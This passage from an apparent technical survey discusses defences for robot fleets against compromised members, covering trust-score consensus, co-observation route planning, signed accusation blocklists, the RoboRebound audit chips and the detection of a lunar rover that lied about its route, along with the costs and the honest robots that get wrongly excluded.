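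In this rule, the weight on each robot's starting value fades to zero, so the robots eventually agree fully. They never do under the rule described earlier that keeps this weight constant. The designer sets how fast the weight fades by choosing $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ brings agreement sooner but gives attackers more influence, which can increase the error.

Ballotta and colleagues tested the method on two simulated platoons of ten vehicles each that had to merge and agree on a speed. Ten malicious vehicles always reported the maximum speed of 40. Every honest vehicle had two honest and two malicious neighbours, and cutting any link between honest vehicles would have split them into two groups. This network is far too sparse for W-MSR. About 40% of the evidence on malicious vehicles was misleading, as was about 35% of the evidence on honest ones.

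The researchers ran 1,000 simulations and counted a run as failed if the vehicles were more than 0.1 from the correct speed after 1,200 rounds. They compared their method, using $\gamma = 0.015$, to one that waits for 200 rounds. The two methods failed about as often, but the failed runs were off by an average of 0.58 with the new method and 4.1 with the waiting method. Across all runs, the average error was 0.027 with the new method and 0.14 with the waiting method. The waiting method almost always failed when the waiting period ended before the vehicles had judged all their neighbours correctly.

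The simulations behind these results drew evidence at random from fixed distributions instead of using real radios, and their messages arrived instantly and without losses. Someone still has to choose $\gamma$ for the whole fleet in advance, because robots that each choose their own fading weights do not reach the correct value, even without attackers.

### An attacker who behaves well at first

The methods so far assume that an attacker's evidence is bad on average from the start. Suppose instead that a robot's evidence averages 0.7 while it behaves well and 0.3 while it attacks. If it behaves well for 1,000 messages, its trust score reaches about 200. It can then send about 1,000 false messages before the score falls below zero. An attacker that lies in only 40% of its messages averages 0.54, so its score keeps rising and its neighbours never stop trusting it.

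Letting confidence in the starting values fade gradually does not help against a patient attacker either. With $\gamma = 0.015$, the weight of those values after 1,000 rounds is less than one millionth, so they no longer restrain the robots when the attack begins.

Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, replace the fixed threshold of zero with a comparison between neighbours. Each robot finds the neighbour with the highest trust score and ignores any neighbour whose score is too far below that. The permitted gap grows over time, for example as $2n^{0.6}$ after $n$ messages. Chance differences between honest neighbours' scores grow more slowly, roughly with the square root of $n$. The score of an attacker that lies at a steady rate falls behind in proportion to $n$, so it eventually exceeds the permitted gap.

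The table shows roughly how many messages each rule needs to catch different attackers, given the averages of 0.7 and 0.3 and a permitted gap of $2n^{0.6}$.

| Attacker's behaviour | Threshold of zero | Growing gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in every message | 1 | 56 |
| Behaves well for 1,000 messages, then always lies | 1,000 after it starts lying | 380 after it starts lying |
| Lies in 40% of messages | Never | 550 |
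| Lies in 10% of messages | Never | 17,700 |

The comparison catches attackers that the fixed threshold misses, but it is slower to catch one that lies openly. At ten messages a second, it would take half an hour to catch the attacker that lies in a tenth of its messages. Akgün and colleagues prove that the honest robots eventually judge all their neighbours correctly and agree, even if attackers adapt to their own past behaviour. This requires attacks frequent enough for the attacker's expected shortfall to outgrow the permitted gap, and a robot needs at least one honest neighbour for comparison.

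An attacker that lies once and then behaves well does not meet this condition, but can still do lasting damage. As in the plain averaging example, a single report of 100 from a trusted fifth robot permanently moves four honest robots from 13 to 30.4. A tighter limit on plausible values reduces the damage. If the robots reject anything above 20, a single false report can raise them to at most 14.4.

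Robots could react faster by counting only recent evidence. If they averaged the evidence from the last 50 messages and used a threshold of 0.5, the attacker that waited for 1,000 messages would lose its neighbours' trust after about 25 lies. But the robots would continue to occasionally misjudge honest neighbours, because they would never have more than 50 pieces of evidence. They would also usually still trust an attacker that lies 40% of the time.

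More evidence doesn't correct an error that repeats in every message. An honest drone that stays in line with an attacker in open sky keeps looking like a fake, so its trust score falls with each message and the receiver becomes more certain of the wrong answer. This violates the assumption that the evidence about an honest robot is right on average.

Some attackers don't need to behave well first, because their lies don't affect the radio evidence used to score them. A compromised robot that uses its own name and reports its true position has the same kind of fingerprint as an honest one. Its trust score will keep rising even if it sends a false altitude or claims that a blocked aisle is clear. When the evidence comes from radio directions, the guarantee that honest robots can withstand a majority of attackers therefore covers only invented robots and false positions. To catch other lies,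 robots need evidence about the claim itself, such as a camera image of the aisle, and they can collect that only for what their sensors can see.

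## Audits, accusations and trusted hardware

A compromised robot that uses its own name and reports its true position can keep a good trust score while misleading the fleet in other ways. To find such a robot, the other robots have to check what it does. Some defences compare a robot's movements with its planned route, and others compare its commands with those its program should have produced. The fleet can then ignore or shut down a robot that fails the check.

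### Routes that keep robots in sight of one another

Suppose a fleet manager sends a robot past a closed zone where people are working. If an attacker controls the robot, it can drive into the zone while reporting that it is still on its route. Wardega, Tron and Li, in *Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks*, propose choosing routes so that other robots would notice the detour.

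Each robot tells the manager which robots it sees. The manager knows from the plan who should see whom and when, so it raises an alarm if an expected sighting doesn't happen or an unexpected one does. The planner looks for routes on which no robot can reach the protected zone without causing an alarm, even if the attacker knows the whole plan. In an example with two robots on a 5-by-5 grid, the shortest routes keep the robots apart, so one has time to visit the protected square and return. The secure routes bring the robots next to each other halfway through, so neither can reach the square without missing the meeting.

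Ordinary plans rarely offer this protection. On 8-by-8 grids without obstacles, 89–98% of ordinary plans allowed an undetected attack, depending on the number of robots. Secure plans take much longer to compute. For two robots on small grids with four obstacles, 12 of 50 ordinary plans were already safe, and the planner secured another 36 within two hours each. For five robots on 15-by-15 grids, it secured only 7 of 50 and ran out of time on the rest.

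Yang and Tron (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning*, calculate how far a robot can stray between two sightings. If others see it at point $q_1$ at time $t_1$ and at $q_2$ at time $t_2$, and its top speed is $v$, it can have visited a point $q$ in between only if

$$|q-q_1| + |q-q_2| \le v\,(t_2-t_1)$$

The points a robot can visit between two sightings and still reach the second on time form an ellipse. Suppose the sightings are 6 metres and 10 seconds apart, and the robot can drive at 1 m/s. Halfway between them, it can be up to 4 metres off its route. If the sightings are 7 seconds apart, it can stray only 1.8 metres. The planner has to keep these ellipses clear of every forbidden zone.

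Sometimes no such plan exists. In a test with three robots exploring an area of 10 by 10 metres, Yang and Tron had to add a checkpoint, such as a fixed camera, and one corner still went unexplored. Their remedy is to add spare robots that move between routes to watch the others, while at least one robot stays on each original route. The fleet keeps its best routes, but the operator has to pay for extra robots that mostly watch others.

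Planned sightings detect an intrusion but don't physically prevent it. Boston University's *Modeling physical masquerade attacks* (2025) distinguishes cautious attackers, which avoid any risk of detection, from bold ones, which accept some. A bold attacker can drive into the closed zone and may hurt someone before it misses its next sighting. The original method also assumes a single attacker, since two compromised robots could falsely confirm each other's positions.

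### Telling robots less about the plan

A cautious attacker needs to know where the other robots will be. *HoLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the manager announce only the next few steps of the plan. Before each announcement, the manager checks whether those steps would let any robot be certain of reaching a forbidden square unseen. If so, or if the check is inconclusive, the manager announces fewer steps. This deters any number of cautious attackers, as long as they don't know about one another and can't coordinate.

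Bold attackers may still try to enter a forbidden square. In simulations with 100 robots on a 32-by-32 grid, the manager missed 22% of their intrusions. It missed nearly all of them when it relied on the robots' own position reports and announced the whole plan. Frequent sightings helped most. Bold attackers reached the forbidden square in fewer than 10% of runs when they never went 15 steps without being seen, but in about 70% when the longest gap between sightings was 40 steps. Smaller fleets did worse because their robots met less often.

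Checking the announcements for 100 robots, whose plans averaged 49 steps, took an average of 2.1 minutes on one processor core. The manager can divide the work among several cores. Short announcements also make the robots more dependent on the network. A robot that knows only its next step has to stop if the following message is late, so an attacker with a jammer can halt it sooner.

### Accusations without proof

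In a swarm without a manager, nobody can compare sightings with a plan. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) lets the robots accuse one another instead. Any robot with an identity issued by the fleet's authority can sign an accusation, which names the accused but contains no evidence. Honest robots pass on every accusation they receive, so accusations spread through the swarm.

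The rules for making an accusation depend on the job. Suppose a swarm is following a target that moves at no more than 1 m/s. A robot reports that the target was at a certain spot 3 seconds ago, but an honest robot now sees it 10 metres from there. The target can have moved at most 3 metres, so the honest robot accuses the sender. Robots also accuse a sender if they are close enough to see the reported position but find no target there.

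Other robots can't tell whether an accusation is true. But if honest robots never accuse one another, at least one of the accuser and the accused must be Byzantine. Each robot therefore looks for a maximum matching, the largest set of accusations in which no robot appears twice, and ignores reports from both robots in each chosen pair. All honest robots use the same calculation, so they arrive at the same blocklist once they have received the same accusations.

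In an example with seven robots, robots 1 and 6 are Byzantine and report false positions for the target. Robot 3, the only one that can see the real target, accuses both. Robots 0 and 5 drive to the false positions, find nothing, and accuse robots 1 and 6 respectively. The calculation pairs robot 0 with robot 1 and robot 3 with robot 6, so the swarm ignores all four. Robots 0 and 3 still follow the target and pass on other robots' messages. Pairing robot 6 with robot 5 instead would have kept robot 3's reports, but the choice of pairs doesn't depend on which honest robots are most useful.

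This rule limits the damage from false accusations. Each pair contains at least one Byzantine robot, so F Byzantine robots can cause the swarm to ignore at most F honest ones. A liar that accuses 50 honest robots gets at most one of them blocked, and is blocked along with it. To be sure of blocking every liar, the swarm needs at least two honest accusers between any two liars, at least three between any three, and so on, which is why robot 3 alone could not have got both liars blocked.

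| | W-MSR, which discards outliers | Blocklist protocol |
|---|---|---|
| F known in advance | Yes | No |
| Network that is sufficient | (2F+1)-robust | Messages get through even if any F robots refuse to relay them |
| Honest robots needed to report something new | F+1 | 1 |
| Effect of lies | Limited from the start | Possibly large until the swarm blocks the liars |

The blocklist protocol needs fewer links because accusations are signed. A Byzantine relay can withhold an accusation but can't alter it, so one route through honest robots is enough to deliver it.

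Wardega and colleagues compared the blocklist with W-MSR in simulation, with 200 honest and 100 Byzantine robots following a target. With the blocklist, the honest robots soon tracked the target almost without error. The paper gives both 200 and 400 control steps as the time needed to block all the attackers, which would be about 7 or 13 seconds at 30 steps per second. W-MSR with F = 100 was so strict that information about the target's movements couldn't spread. With F = 15, some robots could follow the target, but the attackers kept misleading others.

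The result is impressive for a swarm in which a third of the robots lie, but in blocking all 100 attackers, the swarm also ignored 100 of the 200 honest robots. Attackers could also do harm before they were blocked. In a second simulation, 45 Byzantine robots sent clock readings that were 1,000 steps ahead, and some honest clocks jumped by that much until the swarm had blocked all the attackers, after about 400 steps. Drones that accepted a false altitude for that long might crash.

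The protocol also depends on honest robots never making a false accusation. If an attacker shifts the position that an honest robot gets from satellite navigation, the robot may look for the target in the wrong place, find nothing and accuse a truthful sender. The swarm may then ignore both the accuser and the sender, though both are honest, and the limit of one honest robot ignored per liar no longer holds. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work.

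### RoboRebound's two trusted chips

Robots on a blocklist can still ram others or block their path. In *RoboRebound*, Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) present a defence that can also cut off a robot's motors and radio. They surveyed 34 protocols for transport, warehouses, target tracking, guarding and mapping. In every one, robots acted on hard-to-check reports from other robots.

A simulation of 125 robots flocking to a destination among obstacles showed the possible damage. Ten compromised robots sent messages in other robots' names, falsely reporting that those robots were between the honest ones and the destination. As with the phantom robot in the earlier flock example, this held back even honest robots that received no false messages.

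Other robots could audit a robot by replaying its log, but a compromised robot can falsify the log. If it wants to turn left, it can invent a strong wind from the right that would justify the turn. It can also log one motor command and carry out another. RoboRebound therefore adds two small chips whose programs the main computer can't change. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other sits between the main computer and the motors and radio. Each chip passes on the data and keeps a running hash of it:

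$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the latest entry and $H$ is a hash function. If the main computer later changes, removes or invents an entry, the log no longer matches the hash. An audit of robot 5 works as follows:

1. Robot 5 sends a neighbour its log since the last audit, its saved state from the start of that period, and the hashes from both chips. An authentication code protects each hash. The request also carries a timestamp from the motor chip.
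2. The neighbour recomputes the hashes to check that the log is complete and unaltered.
3. It starts a copy of robot 5's control program from the saved state, feeds in the logged sensor readings and messages, and checks that the program produces the logged commands and outgoing messages.
4. If everything matches, the neighbour's own motor chip issues an approval that is valid only for robot 5 and for a limited time.
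5. Robot 5's motor chip counts its current approvals. If it has fewer than F+1 from different robots, it puts robot 5 into a safe mode and stops relaying its radio messages.

If up to three robots may be Byzantine (F = 3), a robot needs four approvals, so at least one must come from an honest robot that replayed the log successfully. A compromised robot can't escape by ignoring audits or driving out of range, because its approvals then expire.

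Gandhi and colleagues tested RoboRebound in a simulation with 25 robots, where an attacker took over one robot after 15 seconds. Without RoboRebound, the attacker kept the flock away from its destination by sending false messages in other robots' names. With it, the attacker only briefly disturbed the formation before the compromised robot's approvals expired, and the others reached the destination much as they would have without an attack. The chips didn't shut down any honest robot in the experiments.

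The trial shows that the shutdown works, but the attack was easy to prevent. If each robot had signed its messages with its own key, the attacker couldn't have sent messages in other robots' names. A robot that lied about its own position would have better tested what audits add to signatures. RoboRebound should catch that lie too, because the honest program would have reported the position from the sensors.

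### What the audits cost

The chips cost about €3.16 each, and their programs, at 106 and 145 lines, are short enough for people to check carefully. Gandhi and colleagues measured the chips' speed on a real wheeled robot but tested the attack only in simulation. With F = 3, ten neighbours and an audit every 4 seconds, the worst-case load was 17.28% of the motor chip's processing time and 5.99% of the sensor chip's.

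Radio traffic may be a bigger problem. In the simulated flock of 25, each robot's log grew by up to 807 bytes a second. Sending it to four auditors at that rate takes about 26 kilobits per second, compared with about 0.15 for the flock's position messages. The audit traffic is more than the slowest drone radios mentioned earlier can carry, but it would hardly matter on a Wi-Fi link.

### Forty metres before shutdown

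Protocols such as PBFT hide the effects of Byzantine computers by having several computers make each decision. This is difficult to do for a robot's steering. If all the copies of its controller run on the robot, an attacker who captures it may control them all. If they run on other robots, a brief loss of radio contact could make the robot crash. The other robots also can't stop a compromised robot from driving into a shelf, however well they agree.

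RoboRebound instead limits how long a robot can misbehave, which Gandhi and colleagues call "bounded-time interaction". The limit is how long an approval stays valid. They argue such a limit is often enough because a robot's speed restricts the damage it can do in that time. In their flocking test, the formation recovered once the attacker was gone.

Their own example of a dangerous robot shows how demanding this can be. The grocery company Ocado uses warehouse robots that move at up to 8 m/s. If approvals stay valid for, say, 5 seconds, such a robot can travel

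$$8 \times 5 = 40 \text{ metres}$$

after it starts to misbehave. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 8 metres to stop. Gandhi and colleagues suggest keeping some distance between robots, but a warehouse can hardly leave 48 metres around each one. At 1 m/s, the robot would travel 5 metres before braking, which is more manageable.

Shorter approvals would reduce the distance but require more frequent audits. The authentication codes for audits take up about 10% of the motor chip's time, out of a total load of 17.28%. With an audit every half second instead of every 4 seconds, the codes would take up about 80%. A fast robot therefore also needs a separate safety system that stops it before a collision and that its main computer can't switch off.

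### What a perfect replay misses

Replay requires deterministic software, which always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Many flocking and path-following programs can meet this condition. A robot that plans with a language model may produce a different plan during the audit, and its neighbours would also need enough computing power to run the model.

Each robot also needs enough honest neighbours. With F = 3, a robot needs approvals from four honest robots if the three Byzantine ones refuse to help. Colluding robots could try to surround it, but its radio messages can usually reach robots farther away. A jammer is a more serious threat. If it blocks audits everywhere, all approvals expire and the whole fleet stops.

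Cheap chips are too slow for some sensors. In the tests, the chip needed about 28 milliseconds to receive and pass on 2 kilobytes, so it could handle at most about 70 kilobytes a second. A lidar, which maps its surroundings with laser pulses, might produce a megabyte a second. A more powerful chip could handle that much data, but its program would probably be longer and harder to check.

A robot with a deceived sensor still passes every audit. If an attacker shifts a drone's satellite position, the sensor chip records the false position, and the replay confirms that the drone responded to it correctly. A robot that follows a harmful order from a compromised fleet manager also passes, as long as an honest robot would have obeyed the order. Audits miss flaws in the control program too, because the auditors' copies have the same flaws.

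Gandhi and colleagues also assume that attackers don't tamper with the chips. Someone with a soldering iron and enough time could bypass a chip, and a well-equipped laboratory could read out its secrets. All the chips in a fleet share a secret key, so an attacker who extracted it from one chip could forge approvals for any other robot whose main computer they controlled.

Adding the chips to existing robots is hard. Some robots already have a protected area in their main processor that could do the same job, but it is much more complex, which gives attackers more ways in. Such hardware can also support remote attestation, in which a robot proves to others which software it is running. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that few low-cost drones have such defences and that managing the keys for many drones may be difficult.

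### Finding the lunar rover that lied

Rovers from different companies and countries may soon work near each other on the Moon, where nobody can watch them continuously. Under the Artemis Accords, a set of international principles for space exploration, operators can set up safety zones that only certain parties may enter. In *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface*, Holden, Dayoub and colleagues (2026) try to work out afterwards whether a rover entered such a zone and lied about its route.

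Each operator hands over its rover's reported route and sightings of other rovers. Suppose rovers A and B are honest, and C hides a trip into a safety zone. A and B each saw C inside the zone. C reports a route around it, along with sightings of A and B that fit this false route. Standard methods for combining such data try to discard as few measurements as possible. Keeping C's data requires discarding only the two sightings of C, while keeping those sightings requires discarding four measurements from C, so these methods accept the false route.

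Holden and colleagues judge whole rovers instead of single measurements. They consider every possible group of honest rovers and give each group a score:

$$q = \log p_{\text{inside}} - \log p_{\text{across}}$$

Here $p_{\text{inside}}$ is the probability that ordinary error alone would make sightings between members differ from the reported routes by at least this much, and $p_{\text{across}}$ is the same probability for sightings between members and outsiders. For the group of A and B, the score is 6.2 if $p_{\text{inside}}$ is 0.5 and $p_{\text{across}}$ is 0.001, and 0 if both are 0.5. The method trusts the group with the highest score and uses only that group's measurements to reconstruct where every rover went.

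The table shows the results of simulations with five rovers.

| What a sighting measures | Lying rovers | Liars' measurements rejected | Rejected measurements that came from liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and direction | 1 | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| Distance and direction | 2 | 89.2% | 94.2% |
| Direction only | 1 | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Direction only | 2 | 64.6% | 71.7% |

The two standard methods rejected less than 10% of the liars' measurements in every case. In another test, Holden and colleagues used the real routes of three rovers at a site on Earth that resembles a planet's surface. They invented a safety zone, a false route for one rover, and the sightings. The method identified the liar and clearly showed that it had entered the zone.

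The method can still flag an honest rover as a liar. With two liars and sightings that give only a direction, 28% of the rejected measurements came from honest rovers. The method assumes that at least one rover is lying, so its result can't prove that anyone lied. If two groups contradict each other but the reports within each group are consistent, the groups score about the same, and the method has to assume that liars make up no more than half of the rovers. It also compares every possible group, which means 32 groups for five rovers and more than a million for 20.

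### When the excluded robot is honest

When compromised robots are rare, even a good test can exclude more honest robots than compromised ones. Suppose 5 of 1,000 robots are compromised, and a test catches 95% of them but also flags 3% of the honest ones. It will flag about 5 compromised robots and 30 honest ones, so about six out of seven flagged robots are honest.

When a robot is excluded from a fleet with one owner, that owner suffers most of the harm through lost work, although a robot that stops in a public place also obstructs other people. In a fleet with several owners, the excluded robot's owner loses income while the others may gain its jobs, so an owner might accuse a competitor's robots. The blocklist protocol discourages this because accusers risk exclusion too, but for the same reason a company may not report a robot that its own robot has seen lie.

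Fleet-wide results can hide these losses. In the voting tests by Zakir and colleagues, for example, a swarm could keep its estimate accurate while voting out some honest robots, whose owners would gain nothing from that accuracy.

An excluded robot also needs a way to rejoin the fleet. RoboRebound's auditors don't answer when a log fails the replay, so a robot that has shut down for lack of approvals may be compromised or just out of range. Operators could tell which more easily if auditors recorded why they refused.

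*Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (2026) proposes letting robots vote to restrict another robot's privileges but allowing only a human operator to restore them in full. In a fleet of ten with up to three Byzantine robots, a restriction needs seven votes, so the attackers need votes from at least four honest robots. Requiring an operator prevents attackers from voting to restore a compromised robot's full privileges, but it also means that an honest robot restricted at night may have to wait until morning for a review.
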